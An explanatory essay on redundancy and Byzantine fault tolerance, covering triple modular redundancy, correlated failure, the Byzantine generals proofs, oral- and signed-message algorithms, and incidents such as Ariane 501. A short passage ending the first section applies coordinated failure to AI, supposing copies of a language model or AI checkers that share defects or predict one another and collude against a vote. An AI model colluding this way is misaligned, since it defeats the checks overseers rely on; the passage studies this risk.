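# Byzantine fault tolerance and correlated failure in N-version programming

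## What redundancy assumes about faults

Redundancy means building a system from more components than the job needs, so that the system keeps working when some of them go wrong. Airliners carry several flight computers, banks keep their records on several machines, and a spacecraft that nobody can repair may carry three copies of a circuit. In computing, the idea is older than electronics. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) traces it to Charles Babbage, who wanted two human computers to do the same calculation.

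Spare components help only if they do not all fail together, and engineers state that condition in two ways. In work on Byzantine fault tolerance, researchers assume that at most some fixed number of components is faulty and prove that the system then works. The other approach is to assume that components rarely fail together and calculate how often the whole system will fail. Most redundant hardware relies on that assumption, as does N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification.

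### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a component, and a failure is the wrong or missing behaviour it produces. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) puts a step between the two called an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. Suppose a program calculates a bus company's average fare by dividing the takings by the number of passengers, and the programmer forgot to check for zero. The missing check is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. It becomes active when a bus runs empty, and the failure is the nonsense figure that the program produces. Whether a faulty component ever fails in use therefore depends on the inputs it receives.

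What counts as a fault also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the fare program is part of a larger accounting system, its failure is a fault in that larger system. This is why the field speaks of "crash faults" and "Byzantine faults", although both terms describe how a component behaves. A component with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more. A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything. It may send wrong values, even after working correctly for a month, send different values to different recipients, or act jointly with other faulty components. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a battle plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.

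Crash faults are much easier to handle than arbitrary ones, because everything a component sent before it stopped was correct. Lamport and colleagues accept that protecting against arbitrary behaviour is expensive, and that designers often save money by assuming a computer may stop responding but will never send a wrong answer. They consider this assumption unacceptable when a system needs extremely high reliability.

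Throughout the subject, n is the number of components and f is the largest number of faulty ones that the design is meant to tolerate.

### Triple modular redundancy

The textbook arrangement has n = 3 and f = 1. Three identical modules perform the same computation, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority result. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) calculated how much this improves reliability for computers in space and in some military uses, where maintenance during operation is impractical. They credit the idea to John von Neumann.

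Let each module fail with probability p, and let the failures be independent, meaning that the failure of one module makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. The voter gives a wrong result, or finds no majority, when at least two modules fail. A particular pair fails while the third module works with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three fail with probability p³. The system therefore fails with probability

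3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, or about 0.0003. Three modules that each fail once in a hundred tries make a system that fails about once in 3,300.

| Each module fails with probability | A majority of three fails with probability |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |

Voting helps most when each module's failure probability p is already low, because the system's failure probability falls with the square of p. Voting gives no benefit at p = 0.5 and makes the system less reliable above that.

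Triplicating a whole computer can make it less likely to complete a long mission. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with a constant failure rate that must run for as long as its own mean time to failure. A single machine succeeds with probability 0.37. By their formula, three whole machines with a vote on the final output succeed with probability 0.31. Triplicating smaller parts avoids this problem. If the designer divides the computer into 60 modules, triplicates each and votes after each, the probability of success rises to 0.95.

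That figure holds only if the voters never fail. Because real voters can fail, Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated them as well. Even then, dividing the computer into more modules adds more voting circuits that can fail. If each voting circuit works with probability 0.999, the computer's reliability peaks at 0.988, with about 1,000 modules, and any further division lowers it.

All of this arithmetic depends on the modules failing independently, which Lyons and Vanderkulk list among their assumptions. The p² in the formula is the probability that two modules fail together only if one module's failure makes the other's no more or less likely. Suppose the three modules share a defect that causes all their failures. Each still fails with probability 0.01, but they now fail on the same occasions. The voter then receives three wrong answers, so the system also fails with probability 0.01, the same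 as a single module.

Sharing even a small fraction of failures makes the system much less reliable. Suppose a tenth of each module's failures come from the shared defect (probability 0.001) and the rest from separate causes (0.009). The system then fails with probability of about 0.0012, four times the figure under independence, and the shared defect causes four fifths of those failures. Other improvements to the modules cannot bring the system's failure probability below 0.001 until someone removes that defect.

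In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) treat a fault shared by every module as the extreme case. They expect that, more typically, most modules share a fault and outvote the correct minority.

### Threshold guarantees and probability guarantees

A system with a threshold guarantee behaves correctly whatever its faulty components do, provided there are at most f of them. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) gives the standard form, in which a system is "t fault tolerant" (t is f here) if it meets its specification as long as no more than t of its components become faulty during the period of interest. The number of copies needed depends on the kind of fault. If faulty components only stop, and the others can tell that they have stopped, f + 1 copies are enough, because at least one still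 produces correct output. If faulty components may produce any output, a majority vote needs 2f + 1 copies so that the correct ones outnumber the faulty ones.

The count of 2f + 1 assumes that all the correct copies start from the same input. A faulty sensor can give different readings to different copies, and then even correct copies disagree. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that, in general, it takes 3f + 1 components to make sure the correct copies all use the same value.

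Under a probability guarantee, joint failure is rare, provided that failures are independent or their dependence is known. The figure of 0.0003 for three modules is an example. Unlike a threshold guarantee, this type specifies how often to expect failure. It requires knowing how often each component fails and how often components fail together, and both rates may be hard to get.

Schneider prefers the threshold form for stating what a design achieves. It makes the assumptions explicit and measures the merit of the architecture separately from the quality of the parts. If more than f components are faulty, the system might still work, but the design doesn't guarantee it. Someone still has to estimate how likely it is that more than f components are faulty, and Schneider remarks that designers typically choose the threshold from statistics on component reliability.

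The choice of f, the number of faults a system is designed to tolerate, depends on probability. Take four components, each of which fails with probability 0.01, in a system that tolerates one fault. If failures are independent, the probability that two or more components fail is about 0.0006, and f = 1 looks sensible. If the four share a defect that causes all their failures, they all fail together with probability 0.01. The proof that the system tolerates one fault is still valid, but its condition that at most one component is faulty does not hold when the shared defect causes a failure.

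Avižienis and colleagues name two ways in which a design's assumptions about faults can be wrong. A design lacks "failure mode coverage" when components misbehave in ways it did not allow for, as when a computer that was assumed to fail only by going silent sends a wrong number. It lacks "failure independence coverage" when components that were assumed to fail separately fail together. Assuming Byzantine faults addresses the first problem, since it allows for any behaviour, but not the second. A design that withstands f faulty components is not guaranteed to withstand f + 1, and a common cause can produce f + 1 faults as easily as one.

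### What copying protects against

Independence is a reasonable approximation for hardware failures caused by wear. Eckhardt and Lee explain that hardware designers assumed that their components had no common design faults and that separate processes of physical decay were the main source of unreliability. If a solder joint cracks in one unit and a memory chip fails in another a month later, the two events are unrelated, as long as the units do not share a power supply or an overheated cabinet. Schneider relies on the physical and electrical isolation of processors to keep their failures independent. Littlewood and colleagues caution that complete independence rarely, if ever, occurs in practice, but the approximation has served engineers well for physical wear.

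A design defect behaves differently because copying the component copies the defect. Software is the clearest case, since it doesn't wear out and all its faults are design faults in the broad sense. If a program fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody repairs it, so three copies given that input will all fail.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is the standard example. The rocket measured its attitude and movement with two inertial reference systems that had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran in parallel as a back-up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, describes how the software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4 and how the systems' specification did not include the new rocket's trajectory. On that trajectory, a value related to horizontal velocity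 grew too large for the software to convert to an integer. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such exception.

The back-up unit stopped first, 36.7 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, according to the copy of the board's findings at Universität Bielefeld. The rocket swerved, broke up and exploded.

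A processor that has failed at random should shut down so that a healthy back-up can take over. The board found that the Ariane programme habitually considered only random hardware failures, and that the shutdown rule had switched off two units whose hardware was still healthy. ESA's own summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), attributes the loss to specification and design errors in the software. Additional units running the same software would have shut down too.

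Identical copies generally cannot help with design defects, but they sometimes can when a fault shows itself only under a rare combination of inputs, timing and stored data. Such failures are hard to reproduce, and two copies running slightly out of step may not meet that combination at the same moment. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, fault-tolerant machines that ran two loosely coupled copies of their software, in which the second copy let the system survive 82% of software-caused failures. Avižienis and colleagues likewise say that identical copies can cope with these elusive faults, but that a fault that reliably recurs on the same input calls for components with separate designs. Measurement is needed to establish whether separate designs fail separately.

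### Coincident, correlated and coordinated failure

A coincident failure occurs when two or more components fail on the same input, whatever the cause. For example, two tax programs might both get one customer's bill wrong for unrelated reasons, one because of a rounding error and the other because of a mistyped rate. Independent components occasionally fail together like this, at a rate equal to the product of their separate failure probabilities.

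Failures are correlated when programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose two programmers working separately both forget that 2100 is not a leap year. Their programs will both accept 29 February 2100 as a date, and will fail together whenever that mistake affects the result. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, measures correlation with a dependency factor, the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence predicts. If each program fails on 1% of inputs, independence predicts 100 joint failures in a million inputs. A count near 100 gives a factor of about 1 and no sign of correlation, while a count of 2,000 gives a factor of 20.

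Coordinated failure, also called collusion, is joint misbehaviour in which each component takes account of what the others will do. Suppose three servers report an account balance to a voter, and a thief has taken over two of them. Each of the two sends the same false balance because the other will send it too, and either one alone would be outvoted.

Coordinated faults can look like correlated ones in a table of results, but they are much harder to measure in advance. A tester can run two programs on a million inputs, count the joint failures and roughly estimate the dependency factor, as long as the test inputs resemble those in real use. But if a thief controls two of three servers, both can answer all million correctly and report a false balance only when the thief would profit. Their past behaviour then gives no basis for a probability guarantee. A threshold guarantee still holds against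 collusion up to its limit, because Byzantine faults include collusion by definition. But if the limit is one server, the guarantee doesn't cover this thief, who controls two.

People now build systems that have several copies of a language model vote on an answer, or have one AI system check another's work. Copies of a model share defects from its training, and capable models may also be able to predict what the others will do. What can redundancy guarantee when failures are independent, correlated, or coordinated?

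## Why agreement needs more than three times as many components as faults

The 3f + 1 requirement came out of an attempt to build a flight computer. In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with very small stability margins, an idea Lamport traces to the oil embargo against the United States in *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*. Only a computer could fly such an aircraft. According to Lamport's slides, the wings would fall off if the computer stopped for 20 milliseconds.

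SRI International, a research institute in California, designed a computer for the job under a NASA contract. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the design, whose name stands for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. Several ordinary processors run each important task, and any processor that needs the result reads all the copies and takes the majority, usually two out of three. If the votes show that a processor is faulty, the software moves its tasks elsewhere so that the machine can survive another fault later. The reliability target was too demanding to confirm by testing, so the designers set out to prove that the machine met it. Their calculation assumed that hardware faults in different processors were uncorrelated.

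The problem first arose in synchronizing the clocks of SIFT's processors, which had to stay within about 50 microseconds of one another. No clock keeps time that well through a ten-hour flight without correction. The traditional remedy used three clocks, each of which read the other two and set itself to the middle of the three values. This seems safe if one clock is wrong, because the middle value must either belong to a good clock or lie between two good ones.

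That argument assumes that both good clocks get the same reading from the bad one. Suppose clocks A and B are good and A is slightly ahead. Clock C is faulty, and it sends A a time slightly ahead of A's own and B a time slightly behind B's own. Each good clock's own time is then the middle of the three, so neither clock adjusts. This repeats at every synchronization, and A and B drift apart until the system fails.

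C's behaviour is an example of equivocation, which means sending different messages to components that should all receive the same one. A degraded pulse can cause it, because two detectors may register the pulse at different times. Wensley and colleagues could not estimate the probability of such behaviour, so they required the design to tolerate it, even though it might seem "unrealistically malicious".

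Pease and colleagues concede that SIFT's designers had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would synchronize the clocks and settle both sensor readings and diagnostic test results. Their 1980 paper grew out of finding that it would not. In a note on the paper, Lamport credits Robert Shostak with the four-processor solution and the impossibility proof, and Marshall Pease with the solution for larger numbers.

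Lamport and colleagues introduced the generals two years later. In a note on the paper, Lamport explains that the well-known dining philosophers puzzle had drawn more attention than it deserved, and that a more important problem needed a story of its own. The generals were Albanian until a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians might object.

### The two conditions

A commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, who are camped apart and communicate by messenger. At most f of the n generals are traitors, and the commander may be one of them. Lamport and colleagues ask for a procedure that meets two conditions:

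1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Meeting both conditions together is difficult, though either is easy to meet alone. If the lieutenants always retreat, they satisfy the first, and if each obeys whatever order he receives, they satisfy the second.

In a computer, the commander is the component that is the only source of some value, such as a sensor or a clock, and the lieutenants are the processors that use it. The conditions ensure only that all the correct processors act on the same reading, which may be wrong if the sensor is faulty. When every component has a value to contribute, as with clocks, the components run the procedure n times, with each as commander once. All the correct ones then hold the same list of values, so any fixed rule, such as taking the median, gives them the same answer. Pease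 and colleagues posed the problem in this form and called it interactive consistency.

The generals send what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. Every message arrives unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message has not come. But the sender controls the contents, so a traitor can lie about what another general told him. Unforgeable signatures would prevent such lies. If messages could be delayed without limit, the generals could not tell a silent traitor from a slow messenger.

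### Why three generals cannot tolerate one traitor

A commander sends each of two lieutenants an order, either "attack" or "retreat", and each lieutenant tells the other which order he received. One of the three is a traitor. The argument uses three situations.

| Situation | Traitor | What Lieutenant 1 hears | What Lieutenant 2 hears | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lieutenant 2 | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he told me retreat" | (traitor) | Lieutenant 1 attacks |
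| B | Lieutenant 1 | (traitor) | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he told me attack" | Lieutenant 2 retreats |
| C | Commander | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he told me retreat" | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he told me attack" | Both do the same |

In A, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, so the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack, whatever Lieutenant 2 says. Lieutenant 1 hears the same things in C, so he cannot tell A from C and attacks in C as well. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat in B, cannot tell B from C, and retreats in C. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently in C, which breaks the first condition. No procedure can avoid this, because any procedure must base a lieutenant's decision on what he hears.

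More rounds of messages would not expose the traitor. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments in this field, and refer them to the rigorous proof by Pease and colleagues, which holds for any number of rounds. In that proof, the traitor in each situation copies what a loyal general would send in another. The traitorous commander in C sends Lieutenant 1 whatever the loyal commander sends him in A, and sends Lieutenant 2 whatever the loyal commander sends him in B. The traitorous lieutenants in A and B send what their loyal counterparts send in C. Each round's messages depend only on earlier rounds, so the traitors can continue indefinitely, and Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in C as in A.

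Approximate agreement is no easier than exact agreement. Suppose the commander names a time of attack, and the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other and, if he is loyal, within ten minutes of his time. Lamport and colleagues show that if three generals could do this, they could also solve the original problem. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. Anyone in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy his decision, or retreat if he had not made one. Loyal lieutenants would always agree, because times within ten minutes of each other could never alone lead one to attack and the other to retreat. Since three generals cannot solve the original problem, they cannot solve this one either. This limit matters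 for SIFT, whose clocks only needed to agree approximately.

### From three generals to any number up to 3f

A larger army with the same proportion of traitors does no better. Suppose a procedure let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six, working out what those two would send and passing on the messages addressed to them. The real commander would play the commander and one lieutenant. Each real lieutenant would play two lieutenants and obey the order his two characters settled on.

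If one of the three real generals is a traitor, at most two of the six characters misbehave, which the procedure supposedly tolerates. All the loyal characters would therefore obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they would obey the commander's order. The three real generals would then have tolerated a traitor, which is impossible, so no procedure for six can tolerate two traitors.

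The same argument works whenever n is at most 3f (and at least 3, since the problem is trivial for two generals). Three real generals can split the n generals into groups of at most f, and each can simulate one group. One traitor then accounts for at most f misbehaving simulated generals. Any solution with oral messages therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1, so more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal.

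### The oral-message algorithm

Four generals can tolerate one traitor. Lamport and colleagues give a recursive procedure, OM(f), that tolerates up to f traitors among n generals as long as n is at least 3f + 1. For f greater than 0, OM(f) uses OM(f − 1).

OM(0) assumes there are no traitors. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant, and each lieutenant uses what he receives, or "retreat" if nothing comes.

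OM(f) has three steps:

1. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant. A lieutenant who receives nothing records "retreat".
2. Each lieutenant passes on the order he recorded to all the other lieutenants. To do so he acts as commander in a fresh run of OM(f − 1), from which the original commander is absent.
3. Each lieutenant now has one value from the commander and one from each of the other lieutenants. He obeys the majority, or retreats if there is none.

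With n = 4 and f = 1, step 2 uses OM(0), so every lieutenant tells the other two what he heard. The table lists all nine messages for each of two runs. In the first, the commander is a traitor and sends Lieutenant 2 a different order from the others. In the second, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 lies about the order.

| Round | From | To | Run 1: the commander is the traitor | Run 2: Lieutenant 3 is the traitor |
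|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander | Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack |
| 1 | Commander | Lieutenant 2 | retreat | attack |
| 1 | Commander | Lieutenant 3 | attack | attack |
| 2 | Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack |
| 2 | Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 3 | attack | attack |
| 2 | Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 1 | retreat | attack |
| 2 | Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 3 | retreat | attack |
| 2 | Lieutenant 3 | Lieutenant 1 | attack | retreat |
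| 2 | Lieutenant 3 | Lieutenant 2 | attack | retreat |

In the first run every lieutenant ends up with two attacks and one retreat. Lieutenant 2 heard "retreat" directly from the commander, but the two attacks form a majority, so all three lieutenants attack. If the commander had sent three different orders, all three lieutenants would hold the same three values, find no majority and retreat.

In the second run, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each receive two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so both obey the loyal commander. They would do the same if Lieutenant 3 told them different things, because each would still have two honest reports against one false one.

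The lieutenants never find out who the traitor was. In the first run, Lieutenant 1 knows only that Lieutenant 2's report conflicts with the rest, which is also what he would see if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 2 were lying. That uncertainty made the problem unsolvable with three generals, but with four the majority gives the right result in both cases.

One round of relaying is not enough when there is more than one traitor. Suppose n = 7 and f = 2, and the commander and one lieutenant are both traitors. The traitorous lieutenant can tell some of the others that his order was "attack" and the rest that it was "retreat", and the loyal lieutenants may then compute different majorities. To prevent this, the lieutenants treat each relayed report as a separate generals problem and settle it with OM(1).

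The proof that OM(f) works has two cases. If the commander is a traitor, there are at least 3f lieutenants, of whom at most f − 1 are traitors. OM(f − 1) tolerates that many traitors in a group of that size, so all the loyal lieutenants obtain the same list of reports and therefore the same majority.

If the commander is loyal, all f traitors may be lieutenants, one more than OM(f − 1) can fully handle. But in this case the loyal lieutenants only need OM(f − 1) to carry a loyal sender's report correctly. Lamport and colleagues prove that it does so when more than 2f + (f − 1) generals take part, and there are at least 3f lieutenants. At least 2f of them are loyal, so the majority value is the commander's true order.

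### The cost in messages, rounds and connections

The total number of messages in OM(f) is

(n − 1) + (n − 1)(n − 2) + … + (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1),

with one term for each round. The smallest army that tolerates one traitor sends 9 messages. For two traitors it takes seven generals and 156 messages, for three it takes ten generals and 3,609, and for four it takes thirteen generals and 108,384. All that work delivers one order from one commander. Lamport and colleagues point out that generals could combine many of these messages, but they expected the number to stay large.

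OM(f) takes f + 1 rounds even when messages are combined, and Lamport and colleagues report a proof by Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch that every solution must allow for that many. Roughly, with only f rounds, a different traitor could disrupt each one, so the loyal generals could not count on any round in which every general followed the algorithm.

OM(f) also assumes that every general can send a messenger directly to every other. Generals without a direct link depend on intermediaries, who may be traitors. According to lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, the exact requirement for a known network is that it be (2f + 1)-node connected, meaning that the remaining generals can still reach one another after any 2f are removed.

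In such a network, any two generals are connected by at least 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediary. A loyal general can send the same message along all of them. Traitors can corrupt at most f routes, so at least f + 1 deliver the original message. If there were only 2f routes, traitors might control half of them, and the receiver could not tell which of two equally common versions was true. With four generals and one traitor, every pair needs a direct link, because two generals without one have only the other two to carry messages between them.

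### Why a trusted voter needs only 2f + 1

Triple modular redundancy can tolerate one faulty module out of three without contradicting the proof, because it relies on a trusted voter. Suppose three computers each calculate an angle for an aircraft's rudder, and a voter attached to the rudder reads all three outputs. The two correct computers send 5 degrees and the faulty one sends something else. The faulty computer cannot misreport what the others calculated, because the voter reads their outputs directly. It also gains nothing by sending different values to different recipients, because only the value the voter receives affects the rudder. A simple majority is therefore enough, so tolerating f faults requires only 2f + 1 computers.

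Even several separate voters would all choose 5 degrees here, because both correct computers send that value to every voter. Their outputs match only if both started from the same input. If that input comes from a sensor that may send different readings to different computers, the computers have to solve the generals problem to agree on it. The sensor is then the commander and counts as one of the n components.

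An engineer can't avoid all this by connecting every computer to the sensor with the same wire. Lamport and colleagues explain that a faulty sensor can put out a signal halfway between a 0 and a 1, which some computers will read as a 0 and others as a 1.

### Byzantine faults without traitors

Something close to this happened with the space shuttle. NASA's *Test Stories*, a page edited by Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll, describes two cases in which the shuttle's four main computers received different data from the same source. In the first, which happened in a laboratory, a technician had fitted the wrong resistors at the end of a data cable. Signals reflected off them and set up a standing wave, which was strong at two of the computers' connection points and weak at the other two. The computers split two against two, so a vote could not settle the disagreement.

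The second case occurred on 13 May 2008, while a shuttle was taking on fuel for mission STS-124. One computer disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest. The ground crew stopped the countdown. During troubleshooting the last two computers also disagreed with each other, so no two of the four agreed. All four computers were healthy, and the fault was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to them. As the crack opened, the diode weakened some of the bits, and the computers with less sensitive receivers were the first to stop detecting them.

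According to NASA, four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but the fault-handling software was not designed to handle it. Having 3f + 1 components is necessary, but it doesn't help unless the components also exchange and compare what they received.

Researchers in a European project deliberately produced the same kind of fault by bombarding a controller chip with heavy ions. The chip ran TTP/C, a communication system designed for cars with electronic steering and brakes. The radiation flipped bits at random, and in some runs the chip began sending its messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted an early message, while chips with slower clocks rejected it. TTP/C's membership service then stopped the two groups from communicating because they disagreed about which messages were valid. A recovery rule shut down the smaller group, but if the damaged chip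 kept running, it went on splitting the remaining chips. This caused several complete system failures in many thousands of runs. NASA notes that TTP/C's clock synchronisation could have tolerated the bad timing on its own, but it depended on the membership service. Later versions of the chip added protection against flipped bits.

A similar disagreement occurred in an airliner on 14 June 2020, when an Airbus A330 landed at Taipei and all three of its primary flight control computers shut down, disabling the spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers. The crew stopped about ten metres from the end of the runway. Each computer had one channel that issued commands and another that checked it. The two channels were not synchronised closely enough, so they read different values for the same input, and each computer registered the mismatch as its own failure. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine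 Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that this was the generals problem and that Lamport's solution would have prevented it.

The incident shows that two healthy channels can disagree just by reading a changing value at different moments. Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, expected the recommended repairs to make a recurrence less likely but not to remove the underlying weakness. He added that the same components on the A330 had suffered an earlier Byzantine failure in service, which those who reported it had not recognised as one. A synopsis published by RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, mentions another series of incidents, which Driscoll and three colleagues described in 2003. These incidents affected the digital control system of a major airliner type and almost led to its grounding.

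These cases show that ordinary hardware produces Byzantine faults, but not how often. If engineers fail to recognise such faults, as Driscoll believes, accident records will undercount them. The designer of a system that must almost never fail would need good evidence that Byzantine faults are rare before designing without protection against them, and SIFT's designers lacked that evidence.

Many designers left them out anyway, perhaps because the solutions needed so many processors and so much computing time. RVS suggests that this is partly why practitioners were slow to take the problem seriously. Driscoll writes that the Boeing 777's cockpit computer system, which he helped design, has full protection against Byzantine faults. But the designers of the plane's flight controls discovered the problem late, when the data network no longer had enough spare capacity for a full exchange of messages.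 They settled for a mechanism similar to signed messages, whose protection is harder to prove.

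## What signed messages change, and what message delay takes back

Without signatures, three generals cannot tolerate one traitor, because a lieutenant who hears conflicting reports cannot tell who is lying. Signatures solve this because a lieutenant who claims that the commander ordered a retreat has to show the signed order, and he can't if the commander never signed one. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, they can compare the two messages and see that the commander is the traitor.

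Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or secretly alter his signed messages, and that anyone can check a signature. They assume nothing about the traitors' signatures, so traitors may sign on one another's behalf.

### The signed-message algorithm

Their algorithm, SM(f), has three steps:

1. The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
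2. Each lieutenant keeps a set of the different orders he has seen. When a properly signed order arrives that is not in his set, he adds it. If fewer than f lieutenants have signed that message, he adds his own signature and sends it to every lieutenant who has not signed it.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant looks at his set. If it contains one order, he obeys it. If it is empty, he retreats. If it contains several, he applies a rule that all the lieutenants share, such as "retreat".

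With three generals, a traitorous commander might send "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Each lieutenant forwards what he received, so both hold the set {attack, retreat}. Both then retreat, and both know the commander is the traitor. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a traitorous Lieutenant 2 can forward that order or say nothing. Either way, Lieutenant 1's set contains only "attack", and he obeys.

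The proof for larger numbers is shorter than the one for OM(f), the algorithm for unsigned messages. If the commander is loyal, only one order with his signature exists, and every lieutenant receives it directly. If he is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants must end up with identical sets of orders. When a loyal lieutenant receives a new order that fewer than f lieutenants have signed, he forwards it to everyone who lacks it. If f lieutenants have signed it, at least one of them is loyal, because the commander is one of the f traitors and so at most f − 1 lieutenants are. That loyal signer has already sent the order to the others.

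This argument does not require a loyal majority, so SM(f) works for any number of traitors, although with fewer than f + 2 generals there may be only one loyal general and nothing to agree on. SM(f) also needs far fewer connections than OM(f), which depends on having more honest routes than corrupt ones. With signatures, one honest route is enough, so the loyal generals only need to reach one another through other loyal generals.

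Signatures for this purpose can be simple if the only danger is random malfunction. Lamport and colleagues suggest giving each processor a secret odd number. To sign a message, the processor multiplies it by that number and keeps the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A broken processor without the secret number would produce the right signature by chance with a probability of about 1/P. Protection against an intelligent attacker requires real cryptography. In a note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport complains that most people have missed this distinction, so they rule out signatures as too expensive and build systems with 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would do.

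### Deadlines and the Dolev–Strong protocol

Step 3 of SM(f) requires each lieutenant to know when no more messages can arrive. If preparing and delivering a message takes at most 9 milliseconds and correct clocks differ by at most 1 millisecond, each hop takes at most 10 milliseconds by the receiver's clock. A message with three signatures should therefore arrive within 30 milliseconds of the start.

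A traitor can exploit a deadline that lets a lieutenant accept an order too late to forward it. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, gives an example with two rounds and one traitor, the commander. He sends nothing in round 1, then sends a signed "attack" to Lieutenant 1 alone in round 2. Lieutenant 1 accepts the order but has no time to forward it, so he attacks while the others, who have received no orders, retreat.

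The remedy is to accept an order in round k only if k different generals have signed it, starting with the commander. The late "attack" has one signature in round 2, so Lieutenant 1 ignores it. An order that arrives in the last round, f + 1, needs f + 1 signatures, so at least one belongs to a loyal general, who has sent the order to everyone else. Decentralized Thoughts notes that the original statement of SM(f) omits this rule. Lamport and colleagues come close to stating it later in their paper, where they discuss time-outs and tie the waiting time to the number of signatures.

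Dolev and Strong made the rule explicit in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (1982), though researchers usually cite the 1983 journal version of the work. They also noticed that a lieutenant need only forward the first two orders he accepts, because two different signed orders already prove that the commander is a traitor. With this limit, no loyal general sends more than two messages to any other. With thirteen generals and four traitors, the loyal generals send at most 2 × 13 × 12 = 312 messages, compared with 108,384 for OM(4).

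Signatures do not reduce the number of rounds. Dolev and Strong proved that f + 1 rounds are still necessary, even if the faulty components never lie and only fail to pass messages on. Randomized protocols can need fewer rounds on average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes one that takes ten rounds on average, however large f is, if the attacker has to choose in advance which components to corrupt. The protocol requires n = 2f + 1.

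### When signatures still require 2f + 1

Sources on signed messages appear to contradict one another. Lamport and colleagues allow any number of traitors, but Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives 2f + 1. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes the same puzzle in later work, where Dolev and Strong tolerate up to 99% faulty components and other papers prove that tolerating more than 50% is impossible.

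Part of the explanation is that the papers solve different problems. SM(f) and the Dolev–Strong protocol solve broadcast, in which one sender's value is distributed. In the other common problem, usually called Byzantine agreement, every component starts with its own value, and if all the correct components start with the same value, they must choose it. Katz points out in lecture notes that this requirement makes sense only if fewer than half the components are faulty.

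An example with four components and f = 2 shows why. Suppose A and B start with 0, C and D start with 1, and all four follow the protocol. A and B can't rule out that C and D are faulty and only acting as if they had started with 1. In that case every correct component started with 0, so A and B must choose 0. By the same reasoning, C and D must choose 1. But all four are correct, so correct components have disagreed. Signatures don't help, because no component forged or altered a message.

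With 2f + 1 components, this problem does not arise. Each component broadcasts its starting value with the Dolev–Strong protocol, and all of them take the majority of the resulting list. At least f + 1 of the values come from correct components, so if those values agree, they form the majority.

People or machines outside the group face a similar limit. Suppose three of five servers are faulty, and a customer who was offline asks all five what they decided. The faulty servers can give the same false answer and outvote the two correct ones. The correct servers could show the customer their signed messages, but under the Dolev–Strong rule an order counts only if it arrived on time, and a server cannot prove when an order arrived. A customer who had been online throughout could have checked the deadlines. Sridhar and colleagues therefore trace the conflict between 99% and 50% to assumptions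 about these outside clients, including whether they are always online and whether they send messages.

With signatures, the correct flight computers from the previous section can agree on a sensor's reading no matter how many of the others are faulty, but the voter at the rudder still works only if most of the computers are correct.

### With no limit on delay, one crash is too many

Everything so far assumes a synchronous system, in which message delay has a known bound. Without that bound, a timeout cannot reliably show whether a component has crashed or is only slow.

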